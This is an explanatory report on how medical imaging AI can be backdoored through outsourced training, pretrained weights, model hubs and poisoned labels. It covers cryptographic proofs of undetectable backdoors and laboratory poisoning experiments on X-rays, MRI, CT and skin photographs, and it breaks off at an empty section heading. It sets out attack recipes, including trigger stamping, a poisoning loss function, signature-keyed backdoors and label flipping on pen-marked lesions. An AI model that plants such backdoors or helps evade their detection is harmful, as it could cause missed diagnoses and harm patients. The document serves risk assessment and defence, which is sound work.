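# Outsourced Training and Pretrained Models in Medical Imaging: Tampering Risks and Supply-Chain Controls

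## How medical imaging models are built from other people's data, weights and training services

Medical imaging AI is software that takes an X-ray, a scan, a retinal photograph or a microscope slide and returns a finding, such as a diagnosis or an outline around a tumour. Almost all of it now uses neural networks. A neural network performs a long series of calculations using millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers on example images match the answers people gave. The weights contain whatever the network has learned, and an engineer cannot read them line by line like ordinary code.

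According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, radiology accounts for 1,094 of the 1,430 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by the end of 2025, and 67.8% of the 740 manufacturers have just one device. A company with one product has little reason to collect all its own images and train a model from scratch, so it will usually start from a pretrained model, a network that someone else has already trained on a large dataset.

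Each outside supplier of data, weights or training services has a chance to alter the model. The most important alteration here is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes triggers that are visible patches, faint changes to the pixels or features of the scene itself. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. Someone who already holds the weights can also change them directly.

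*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan et al., 2020) identifies six points where a model can be exposed to a backdoor attack: software code, outsourced training, pretrained models, data collection, collaborative training (several institutions train one model without pooling their data) and the model after deployment. An ordinary chest X-ray product can be exposed at five of these points, or at all six if several hospitals train it together.

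### The path of one chest X-ray classifier

A company that wants software to flag pneumothorax, air trapped around a collapsed lung, first needs many labeled images. For the FDA-cleared chest X-ray system in *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities*, 17 radiologists annotated 341,355 cases from 15 hospitals and clinics, producing about 6.2 million labels. If they split the work evenly, each supplied about 365,000 labels, so one careless or dishonest radiologist could affect about 6% of the total. The hospitals control the images, the radiologists control the labels, and whoever runs the database can change both. Rechecking every label would take roughly as much work as making them did. *StealthMark* (2026) describes how physicians supply the labels and later judge the model's clinical validity, while engineers do the training in between, a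 division of work that allows third parties to get involved.

Next the company looks for a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) for later steps to use. The oldest choice is a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. *On dataset transferability in medical image classification* (2024) cites RadImageNet, an open radiology dataset from 2022 that serves the same purpose. MedCLIP was trained on chest X-rays and clinical text. BiomedCLIP was trained on 15 million figure-caption pairs from research articles, according to Microsoft's model card, *BiomedCLIP-PubMedBERT_256-vit_base_patch16_224*.

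Whoever pretrains a model chooses the data, the labels or captions, the code and the final weights. They also choose the random seed, which is the number the computer uses to generate the starting weights and the order of the images. Someone who downloads the model cannot easily tell whether the seed was drawn at random or picked for a purpose.

*Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) considers pretraining fairly safe from tampering, because well-known companies such as OpenAI and Google do it and their datasets are too large and varied to poison easily. That assumption about motives and procedures fits medicine only loosely, since some medical models learn from sites where anyone can post. According to *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025), the pathology model PLIP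 learned from 208,414 image-caption pairs from public sources that included Twitter, and another, KEEP, drew partly on YouTube. MedCLIP has a different weakness, which the 2024 paper also describes. Its training method matches images with texts that carry the same diagnostic label, even when they come from different patients, so a single mislabelled X-ray can be paired with every report that carries the label it was wrongly given.

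The pretrainer then uploads a checkpoint, the file that stores the weights, to a model hub. The largest, Hugging Face, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). The uploader controls the file, and anyone who downloads it can change it and post it again under another name. Jin and colleagues regard this release stage as the weakest, and their reasoning is easier to accept here because copies circulate routinely. At least two outside conversions of BiomedCLIP have appeared on Hugging Face. For *Huggingface-friendly BiomedCLIP*, the user chuhac renamed parts of the checkpoint and gave loading instructions that let the repository's own code run on the user's machine. The other, *BiomedCLIP ViT patch16 224*, offers the model in a more convenient format. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with either, but they show that a developer can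 end up with a stranger's copy of a Microsoft model simply because it is more convenient.

The company's own engineers do the fine-tuning. They remove the encoder's last layers, add a new one for pneumothorax, and train on their own labelled X-rays. They may adjust the whole network or leave the encoder "frozen" and train only the new layer, in which case the outside supplier's remaining weights go into the product unchanged. The engineers now control the data, the seed, the final weights and all the code except the public software libraries they use for training. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons such a library needs no access to anyone's data or model and could reach the largest number of victims.

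Before a trained network can be used, someone has to package its weights with the code that resizes the X-ray, the settings and the decision threshold. The open-source toolkit MONAI has a standard "bundle" that holds weights, training settings, metadata and inference code. MHub.ai ships containers, which are sealed packages with all the software a model needs. Whoever builds the package could swap the weights or, less conspicuously, alter the few lines that prepare the image. *MHub.ai* (2026) notes that the MONAI Model Zoo and Hugging Face make models easy to find but do not enforce uniform data handling or complete metadata, so the person who downloads a package has to work out what it contains.

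The manufacturer keeps control during regulatory clearance. The FDA can ask questions or refuse a device, but it reviews what the company submits. For example, the Indian company Qure.ai trained its chest X-ray product, qXR-Detect, on about 2.5 million scans from the US, the EU, India, Vietnam and Brazil, according to Innolitics' database entry *qXR-Detect*. The FDA's clearance letter (2026) places the product in Class II, the moderate-risk group. The clearance also includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets a manufacturer make agreed kinds of change to the algorithm later without a new application, as AuntMinnie's *Qure.ai secures FDA clearance for chest x-ray CAD software* reported. This arrangement is sensible, though each retraining returns to the earlier development steps.

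Public documents seldom show which pretrained model, if any, a cleared product was built from. *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (Innolitics, 2026) searched the summaries of 510(k) clearances, the FDA route for devices substantially equivalent to ones already on the market. Only two summaries contained the term "foundation model", which usually means a large pretrained model meant for many tasks. Innolitics linked 14 devices to such models in all, but it inferred the link for eight of them from press releases, research papers or the breadth of the product's functions, so the true count could be lower or much higher. The FDA has said it will explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models.

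In hospitals, the software usually runs automatically. At the site in *Navigating the Spectrum*, the image archive sent each chest X-ray to a separate server on the premises, where commercial AI software analysed it and returned the results to the radiologists' workstations. Hospital IT staff and the vendor control that server and could replace the weights or the code. Anyone who handles the images before they reach the server could add a trigger to them. Gao and colleagues also describe attacks in which another program on a shared server flips individual bits of the weights in memory, which no inspection before deployment would catch.

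### Three kinds of outsourcing

"Outsourced training" covers arrangements that leave the customer with very different amounts of control.

A company that rents only computing power writes the code, supplies the data and picks the seed itself, but the owner of the machines could still interfere with the run. *Secure-by-Disguise* (2026), a study of how to hide patients' images from a cloud provider, assumes that the provider is curious about the data but performs the training correctly, and it leaves poisoning out of scope. That is reasonable for a study of privacy, but it gives a customer no assurance about the weights. Some developers avoid the problem by not renting machines. MahmoodLab's *Model Card for UNI*, which documents a widely used encoder for tissue slides from a Harvard laboratory, lists a hospital group's own research cluster as the place of training.

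In commissioned training, the customer gives a contractor data and a specification, and the contractor returns a trained model. Gao and colleagues call this outsourcing and describe it as the easiest setting for an attacker, who has full access to the data, the model and the training process. It is also an ordinary service. Innolitics advertises that it can train a client's models, carry out verification and validation, write the documentation and deal with FDA reviewers. This is not improper, but it means one contract can cover both the training and the tests that are supposed to check it.

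A contractor may return only a trained prompt instead of a whole network. In prompt learning, a developer adapts an image-text model by training the prompt, a few vectors added to the text input, while the model's own weights stay fixed. *BAPLe++* (2026) describes a malicious provider who receives clean labelled data from a customer and sends back a backdoored prompt. Comparing the model's weights with the original would not reveal the backdoor, because the weights are unchanged.

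A customer who buys a finished model has the least say in how it was built. NVIDIA's *Siemens Healthineers Adopts MONAI Deploy for Medical Imaging AI* describes how hospitals can browse and select imaging apps on the Siemens Healthineers Digital Marketplace. According to MONAI, more than 10,000 institutions can access Mayo Clinic's apps there.

The practical difference between these arrangements is what the customer can check afterwards. A company that rented machines can, in principle, run the same job elsewhere and compare the results. One that commissioned the work could use its data and specification to train a second model, although even without tampering, two runs with different seeds will produce different weights. A hospital that bought a product can use its own test images and the vendor's documents.

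### Why developers reuse models, and how much

Developers use pretrained models mainly because labelled scans are scarce. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that annotation needs experts, takes time and runs into privacy rules. Unlabelled scans are plentiful, so a foundation model learns from them first, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, and then needs far fewer labelled examples for a particular disease.

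Computing costs matter too, but for companies, access to data is perhaps the bigger obstacle. MahmoodLab trained UNI in 32 hours on 32 high-end graphics processors, which a well-funded company could rent, but few companies could obtain the 100,402 tissue slides. Later pathology models used even more. *Uncertainty Estimation in Pathology Foundation Models via Deep Mutual Learning* (2026) reports 3.1 million slides for Virchow2, all from the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Computing is also a barrier for small research groups, and *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Learning for Histopathology Patch Embeddings* (2026) reports that encoders trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs remain among the most common starting points, even for tissue slides.

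The accuracy argument for pretrained models is more mixed. Stanford's Magdalini Paschali told MedTech Dive that a foundation model used as supplied may do worse than a narrow tool, but may improve when given some examples. Google's results are consistent with this. In *Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5*, Golden and Mahvar (2026) report that the company's open medical model was 61% accurate on disease findings in CT scans, and they present it as a starting point for developers to adapt. So a pretrained model mostly reduces the need for labeled data, and the accuracy comes with further training.

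Makers' own counts show that reuse is now very large. *Hibou Pathology Foundation Models Now Available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) gives one such count, from the company HistAI for its Hibou pathology encoders.

| Starting point | What it is | Reported reuse | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | Biomedical image-text model | 52,329 downloads in a month, early 2025 | Microsoft |
| UNI | Pathology encoder | 99,860 downloads in a month, mid-2026 | MahmoodLab |
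| Hibou | Family of pathology encoders | More than 1.5 million downloads by August 2025 | HistAI |
| MedGemma | Medical image-text models | "Millions" of downloads and hundreds of variants by January 2026 | Golden and Mahvar |
| MONAI | Toolkit with more than 40 shared models | More than 9.5 million installs; more than 5,000 citing publications | MONAI |

Download counts don't measure how many people use a model or how many patients it affects. One automated system can fetch the same file every night, and some of these models can't be used freely in products. Microsoft rules out any deployed use of BiomedCLIP, and MahmoodLab restricts UNI to non-commercial research unless it gives approval. The counts are better evidence of how many developers depend on a few files than of how many hospitals do.

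Developers also build models from other models. CONCHv1.5, a pathology image-text model, was built from the UNI checkpoint, so a team that uses it also relies on UNI's makers, perhaps without knowing it. Across Hugging Face as a whole, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 21% of downloads went to models fine-tuned from another model, 16% to models with continued pretraining, and 7% to models at least two steps removed from the original. Whether a backdoor survives those steps has to be tested by experiment.

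### How training plants a backdoor

The basic recipe is short. The attacker takes some ordinary training images, stamps the trigger on them, changes their labels to the class he wants (the target class) and trains on the mixture. In symbols, with θ for the weights, the attacker looks for the θ that makes this total as small as possible:

L(θ) = mean of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over clean images + λ × mean of ℓ(f(x + Δ; θ), t) over triggered images

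Here f(x; θ) is the model's output for image x, y is the true label, Δ is the trigger and t is the attacker's label. The loss ℓ measures how far an output is from a label. The first term is the one an honest developer would minimise, and it keeps the model accurate on ordinary images. The second trains the model to output t whenever the trigger is present, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. An attacker who can only add images to the dataset influences λ indirectly, through the share of images they poison. An attacker who controls the training can choose λ directly and, as Gao and colleagues warn, add a third term that penalises whatever a known detection method would detect.

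Clean accuracy and attack success rate measure how well a backdoor works. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. An effective backdoor keeps clean accuracy close to that of an untampered model and pushes attack success rate towards 100%.

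Gao and colleagues leave the words "not already in the target class" out of their definition of attack success rate, which can inflate the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 chest X-rays show pneumothorax, and an attacker wants the answer "no pneumothorax". An untampered model that ignores the trigger and is right 95% of the time in both groups will give that answer for 860 of the 1,000 images. Its apparent attack success rate is 86% when counted over all images, but 5% when counted over only the 100 with pneumothorax.

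### Why ordinary validation misses it

Developers normally test a model on images they held back from training. This catches crude poisoning, which lowers overall accuracy, but it misses a backdoor because the backdoor affects only images with the trigger, and the test set contains few or none.

Say the trigger is a small mark that turns up by chance in 1 X-ray in 100,000, and the company tests on 10,000 X-rays. The probability that the test set contains at least one is

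1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%.

Even that overstates the chance of noticing the backdoor. If the attacker's label is "no pneumothorax" and only a tenth of patients have the condition, that label is correct for nine in ten triggered images, and the probability that the backdoor causes even one wrong answer falls to about 1%. Testers would have no reason to single out that error, because a model with 95% accuracy already makes about 500 errors on 10,000 images.

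A bigger test set helps only slowly, since the company would need about 300,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one with the trigger. If the attacker picks a pattern that never occurs naturally, no set of ordinary images will include it, however large. The published lung result for qXR-Detect is an area under the curve of 0.893 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) on scans from 40 US states. This is a fair measure of how well the product reads ordinary X-rays, but a result of that kind would look the same with or without a well-made backdoor.

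Common marks are harder to judge. Jin and colleagues point out that many medical images already contain patches that look like triggers. If a mark appears in 1 X-ray in 1,000, the test set would hold about ten triggered images, about one of them from a patient with pneumothorax. The evidence in the company's own results would then be one missed diagnosis among hundreds of other errors, and someone would have to think of sorting the errors by that mark to find it.

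## What mathematical proofs say about models trained by someone else

Ordinary validation misses backdoors. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some kinds of model, no efficient program can examine a delivered model and determine whether it contains a backdoor, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers an accurate model, then sells applicants a service that changes a few insignificant digits of their application so that the bank always approves the loan. A contractor who trains a chest X-ray classifier has the same opportunity to plant a backdoor.

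### What "undetectable" means

The paper's definitions use three algorithms. Train is the honest procedure, which takes labelled examples and returns a classifier h. Backdoor takes examples from the same source and returns a classifier h̃ together with a secret key, bk. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a nearby input x′ that reverses the classifier's answer:

‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

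The two possible answers are +1 and −1, and γ limits how much Activate can change the input. The change can differ from one image to the next, unlike a fixed mark stamped on every image.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can distinguish the classifiers that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security, much as key length does in encryption. The program may do slightly better than a coin toss, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1 over any fixed power of n as n grows.

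Black-box and white-box undetectability differ in how much of the model the program can access. Under black-box undetectability, it can only submit inputs and get outputs, like a hospital that has bought a finished product. Under white-box undetectability, it has the complete model, including every weight, like a company that has downloaded a checkpoint.

The paper also defines a backdoor as non-replicable if someone who has seen triggered images, even ones they requested, is practically no better at making new ones than someone who has only the model. The definition needs this comparison because image classifiers commonly have adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that happen to fool the model. Someone could find one of these without learning anything about the key.

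### A backdoor that opens with a digital signature

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a backdoor based on a simple checksum. The trainer divides the input's numbers into n groups and picks a secret string of n bits. An added part of the network checks whether the number of non-negative values in each group is odd or even. If all n results match the secret string, the model outputs the sign of one chosen input number. Otherwise, it outputs the original network's answer.

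An input matches by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible for the paper's example of n = 2,048. But anyone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group, plus one more to choose the answer. Pixel values are never negative, but an attacker could flip the lowest binary digit of a pixel instead of its sign. On a 1,024 × 1,024 X-ray, this would change at most 2,049 pixels, about 0.2% of the total, by one grey level each.

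The checksum has an obvious weakness: anyone who opens the network can read the secret string and use it. A digital signature fixes this. Signature schemes have a secret signing key, which produces a signature for a given message, and a public verification key, which lets anyone check a signature but not make one. The trainer builds the verification key into the network and keeps the signing key. The network then treats most of the image as a message w, one bit y as the answer the attacker wants, and n further bits s as a possible signature:

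h̃(w, y, s) = (−1)^y if s is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, s) otherwise

To use the backdoor, the attacker signs (w, y) and writes the signature into the n bits.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, and a secure scheme prevents anyone without the signing key from forging one. So no efficient tester can find even one image on which the models disagree. Collecting triggered images doesn't help, because these schemes remain secure against forgers who have seen many genuine signatures. The result holds for any classifier, and the trainer can add the backdoor without the training data. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

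However, the guarantee covers only black-box testing, in which the tester can't see the model's weights. An engineer who has the weights might notice a signature checker beside the classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues designed a four-layer checker that looks more like an ordinary network, but they could not prove that it would go undetected on inspection.

### Tampering only with the random numbers

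The same paper achieves white-box undetectability for a much simpler kind of network, which uses a method called random Fourier features. Its first layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training sets only the output weights wᵢ:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, one per pixel, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The expression ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its random number, and bᵢ is a random offset.

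A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a slightly different distribution, so that for a secret pattern bk every ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ lands very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5. Adding bk to an image then shifts the angle inside that cosine by 2π × 2.5 = 5π. An odd multiple of π reverses the sign of a cosine, so every term in the sum changes sign and the model's answer flips. (The proof assumes that the original sum was not too close to zero.)

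The trainer follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and could show the customer the random numbers afterwards. To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to distinguish these numbers from genuine Gaussian ones, a problem closely related to "continuous learning with errors". An efficient way to solve that problem would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Post-quantum encryption relies on those lattice problems being hard.

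A similar construction works for one-layer random networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. It depends on the assumption that sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA) is computationally hard. The task here is to detect that a cloud of random points is slightly stretched in a direction that involves only a few coordinates. The assumption rests on a conjecture about finding hidden groups of fully connected points in random graphs.

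These backdoors are easy to copy, because anyone who obtains an image before and after activation can subtract one from the other and recover the key. The cosine version has a more serious flaw, which is that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit two colleagues with spotting this flaw in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. The tampering is still undetectable, but it gives the trainer little advantage over other attackers.

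### Remedies and their limits

Goldwasser and colleagues therefore look for ways to make a model safe without first finding the backdoor.

One approach is verified delegation, in which the trainer supplies a mathematical proof that it ran the agreed algorithm correctly. The proof must also cover the randomness used in training. The customer can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, as long as at least one is honest. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, and the 2022 paper expressed only the hope that the technology would mature. The approach also suits only customers who rent computing power. A hospital that commissions a model because it lacks the expertise to design one has no agreed algorithm to check.

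Another idea is to train the delivered model a little further with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The paper proves that this can have no effect. A trainer can put three copies of a network side by side and add a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to the effect of changing that weight alone, and here that effect is always zero, so no amount of training changes the network.

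An engineer would probably notice a model that doesn't improve with further training. The signature backdoor is more worrying because most natural versions of it survive further training without this trick. Ordinary images never pass the signature check, so further training doesn't change the checker, while the rest of the model improves normally. This assumes the customer keeps the network as delivered. A company that replaces the last layers with its own, as in the pneumothorax example, would probably remove the switch that lets the checker override the rest of the model. The paper leaves open whether the random-number backdoors can be made to survive further training.

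The last remedy is to add random noise to the input several times and average the answers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model's output lies between −1 and 1, the averaged model h̄ satisfies

|h̄(x) − h̄(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) × ‖x − x′‖

This holds for any model, even one built maliciously, so it defends against small triggers. But it can require a lot of noise. In the X-ray example, changing 2,049 pixels by one grey level moves the image a distance of √2,049 ≈ 45. To guarantee that this shifts the output by no more than 0.5, σ would have to be about 350 grey levels. The image may have only 256, so that much noise would hide the anatomy.

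Much weaker noise would stop this trigger, since one wrong bit invalidates a signature. An attacker could respond with an error-correcting code, which Goldwasser and colleagues say would let the backdoor survive noise that is small compared with the trigger. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. The averaging also adds computation. By the inequality the paper uses, getting within 0.1 of the true average with 95% probability takes about 740 noisy copies of each image.

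### Extending the proofs to deep and pretrained networks

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer, which are much simpler than the models used in imaging. In 2024 Kalavasis and colleagues extended the proofs to general networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs was scrambled. Bogdanov and colleagues object that this obfuscation remains far from practical, and that even the honest models in the scheme must contain scrambled circuits. In 2025 Ngo and colleagues applied the signature method to image classification, but with only a black-box guarantee.

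Two other papers start from networks that developers use in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) alter the final layers of pretrained image classifiers. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) exploit directions that a network has already learned. The table compares both papers with the work of Bogdanov and colleagues.

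| Paper | What it proves | What it only tests | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Telling the backdoored model from a noise-added clean copy is at least as hard as sparse PCA | Attack success, evasion of three detectors, survival of fine-tuning | Pretrained classifiers with fully connected final layers; tests on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and ViT-Small |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Honest and backdoored models are statistically close, and only the key holder can find certain pairs of inputs | One small model of clothing images | Deep feedforward networks with a fixed random first layer |
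| Eggen and colleagues | Detection amounts to a statistical test, whose difficulty is a conjecture | Attack success and resistance to five defences | ResNet18 and Vision Transformer |

Choudhary and colleagues leave the encoder alone and change the fully connected layers that turn its embedding into a diagnosis or other label. They pick a secret direction s that involves few coordinates, then search for a faint trigger that pushes the embedding along s. The altered layers amplify that push until it reaches the attacker's class. For a column of weights w, the proof involves three versions:

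original: w; clean copy: w + η; backdoored: w + η + ξs

Here η is random noise across the whole column and ξ is a random number. The proof shows that the clean, noisy copy and the backdoored version are hard to tell apart, but it does not compare the backdoored version with the original. Eggen and colleagues criticise this because the noisy copy no longer resembles weights that training naturally produces. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that the noisy copy is harmless, so a detector that flags it has raised a false alarm. In their tests, the noisy copy gave the same answer as the original on 97.2% to almost 100% of images.

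The argument is mathematically sound, but a buyer has different interests. A hospital might gladly reject any model with unexplained noise in its weights, and the theorem does not rule out a test for that noise. Anyone with the original file could compare it with the supplied model. The proof also does not quantify a detector's advantage for a layer of a particular size, because the sparse PCA assumption is only that this advantage shrinks towards zero as layers get wider.

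The attack's average success rate ranged from 60.8% to 99.6% on small pictures of objects, house numbers and traffic signs. The transformer lost less than 1.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, while ResNet-18 lost up to 9.1, a drop that a customer with a comparison model might well notice. Fine-tuning the final layers on a few hundred clean images cut the attack's success against ResNet-18 on house numbers from 80.4% to 3.1%, but its success against the transformer on objects stayed above 99%.

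Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger result for a more restricted kind of network. The first layer is a fixed random matrix A that compresses n input numbers into m, and the later layers must roughly preserve distances. The trainer chooses a secret pattern z of +1s and −1s, then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an image barely changes what the later layers receive, since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax. Even a detector with unlimited computing power has an advantage of at most roughly √(m/n) in distinguishing this matrix from an honestly drawn one. Assuming that lattice problems are hard, nobody without z can efficiently find pairs of inputs that the first layer maps so close together.

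That bound gives an attacker a strong guarantee only when m is much smaller than n. In the paper's own experiment m is 256 and n is 784, so √(m/n) is about 0.57 and the guarantee is weak. The key makes the model treat two different inputs as nearly the same, but unlike an ordinary backdoor, it cannot force a chosen label. The paper suggests that someone could use this to create false negatives, but a radiologist would usually want a model to give the same answer for an X-ray and for the same X-ray with faint speckle.

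Eggen and colleagues provide the only evidence here from biomedical images. They tested their attack on these and on ordinary photographs. They add a layer just before the output, train the network, and find the direction in that layer that best separates a source class from a target class. They then strengthen the weights along this direction and fold the extra layer into the output layer, so the architecture looks unchanged. They report consistently high attack success with negligible loss of accuracy. That the attack is undetectable is only a conjecture, so it is best read as a laboratory attack whose design borrows from the theory.

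### What carries over to medical imaging

The digital-signature result applies most directly to medical imaging because it covers any classifier. A hospital that can only submit scans and read the answers cannot rule out a backdoor, however many scans it submits. Nor can regulators or outside evaluators who see only a model's outputs.

The proofs are less discouraging for a company that has the weights. They do not show that a backdoor in an ordinary convolutional or transformer encoder trained end to end can escape every efficient detector. Choudhary and colleagues say their method would need a different proof for fully convolutional segmentation networks, which can outline a tumour without fully connected layers. The theorems also do not rule out detecting cruder attacks. Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted by poisoning data probably leave statistical traces.

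Developers usually reuse a model by keeping only its encoder and training a new head, which also helps protect against tampering. The backdoors that Choudhary, Eggen and their colleagues describe depend on altered weights in the final layers, and this practice discards those weights. These attacks therefore suit a contractor who delivers a finished classifier better than someone who uploads an encoder to a model hub.

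An attacker also has to get the trigger to the network intact. The proofs assume that the model receives exactly the image that Activate produced, but imaging software often resizes or compresses a scan first. Shrinking an X-ray from 2,048 × 2,048 pixels to 224 × 224 by averaging blends about 84 original pixels into each new one, so a change of one grey level in a single pixel disappears. Lossy compression would also spoil a plain signature. An attacker who knew the resizing step could compensate by changing whole blocks of pixels, and error correction might help, but the theorems do not show that either would work on real scans. Because each scan needs its own signature, the attacker would also need software to alter images before they reach the model.

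None of this is evidence that anyone has used such methods. Simple data poisoning needs no cryptography and can pass ordinary validation, so an attacker would have reason to use cryptographic methods only if they expected the buyer to inspect the model closely.

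## Experiments with tampering during training on medical images

Data poisoning requires access to the training set or the training run. Researchers have tried it on X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin photographs and tissue slides. In the experiments below, the attacker either supplies the training data or trains the medical model. None of these experiments starts from a pretrained encoder that someone had already tampered with.

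### Early attacks on X-rays and skin photographs

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) poisoned a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays, each labelled for 14 diseases. They stamped a small square of black pixels on 40% of the training images and relabelled each stamped image as showing only the target disease. An attacker could do this without taking part in the training. They trained DenseNet-121, an ordinary image network, four times with different seeds.

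A square of 3 × 3 pixels was enough to trigger the attack. Even at the stage of training least favourable to the attacker, the model assigned the target disease a probability of at least 60% on 99.4% of stamped images. With a cut-off of 90%, the lowest share of stamped images was 67.4%. A square in a random position worked about as well as one in the centre. Overall performance barely changed when only 1 in 1,000 test images carried the trigger.

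The claim that a single black pixel suffices is weaker. The reported 100% success is the highest rate at any stage of training, and by the same measure a model that had never seen the trigger scored 57%. The attack also poisoned 40% of the data, far more than the roughly 6% that each radiologist labelled for the FDA-cleared chest X-ray system, so it suits whoever runs the database.

Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, looked for a trigger that people would not see. Any image can be broken down into waves of different widths. The amplitude records how strong each wave is, and the phase records where its peaks fall, which largely determines the shapes in the picture. The attack leaves the phase alone and blends in some amplitude from an unrelated everyday photograph:

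A′ = (1 − α) × A(scan) + α × A(photograph)

It does this only for the broadest waves, with α at 0.15 or 0.20. The scan keeps its anatomy and changes slightly in shading.

At first, photographs other than the intended trigger set off the backdoor 83% of the time. Feng and colleagues reduced this to 7% by adding decoys, which are training images blended with other photographs but correctly labelled. They used as many decoys as poisoned images, so in the skin experiment the attacker altered about 20% of the training images, twice the stated poisoning rate of 10%. The frequency trigger is harder to see than a plain white patch, but it was no more effective on skin photographs (99.5% success against 99.9%).

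### Triggers that look like part of the image

Later work uses features that medical images already have as triggers. Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) tested three triggers in *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*. For the first, they invisibly changed every background pixel from 0 to 1 in brain MRI slices without a tumour, and labelled the slices as tumours. All three types of network they trained then misclassified slices with the trigger every time. However, many programs would erase this trigger by rescaling brightness so that the darkest pixel becomes zero. Nikulins and colleagues left that step out, and suggest that an attacker could preserve the trigger by keeping one pixel at zero. Their second trigger shifts pixels slightly according to a smooth random pattern called Perlin noise.

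The third trigger is pen ink, which dermatologists sometimes use to draw on the skin around a lesion. The researchers found 335 photographs with pen marks in a public skin collection, 294 of them benign, and labeled all 335 malignant. The trained model then called marked lesions malignant 96% of the time. The attacker only had to change the labels of 294 of the 6,700 images, about 4%, without altering any pixels. One dishonest annotator could do that, which makes this small experiment more worrying than some with higher success rates.

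Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inject Backdoor in Measured Data to Jeopardize Full-Stack Medical Image Analysis System*, tampered with the raw measurements that a CT scanner takes before software turns them into an image. They computed which measurements matter most for the diagnosis and for the image, then used this to design a pattern that fools the classifier without visibly spoiling the scan. A version that ignored image quality reached 100% success but ruined the image. The attack requires access to both the scanner and the classifier's training, because the classifier had also been trained on poisoned data, although Yang and colleagues argue that access to the scanner is enough.

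| Study | Images | Share poisoned | Trigger | Clean performance, untampered → tampered | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nwadike and colleagues | Chest X-rays | 40% | 3 × 3 black pixels | Area under the curve 0.846 → 0.851 | 99.9% (60% cut-off, best stage) |
| Feng and colleagues | Skin photographs | 10%, plus decoys | Blended frequencies | 86.2% → 85.4% | 99.5% |
| Nikulins and colleagues | Brain MRI slices | 10% | Background pixels | Not given → 100% | 100% |
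| Nikulins and colleagues | Brain MRI slices | 10% | Perlin noise | Not given → 97% | 96% |
| Nikulins and colleagues | Skin photographs | 10% of the malignant class | Pen marks | Not given → 95% | 96% |
| Yang and colleagues | Lung CT | Not given | Pattern in raw measurements | 99.8% → 99.2% | 98.4% |

Nikulins and colleagues included triggered images in their test sets, so their clean scores do not measure accuracy on clean images alone. Yang and colleagues randomly split images from only 160 people, so slices from one patient could be in both the training and test sets. This would inflate every accuracy figure in their row.

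Several of these studies also tested whether the trigger could be detected with a heat map, which colours the parts of an image that influenced the model. When the trigger was a black square, the highlighted area moved from the lungs to the sternum, where the square was. Heat maps did not reveal the blended frequencies, because that trigger has no location. For the altered MRI background, the simplest kind of map highlighted the background, but two others highlighted the brain and would have reassured anyone who looked at them.

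### Tampering with outlines of organs and tumours

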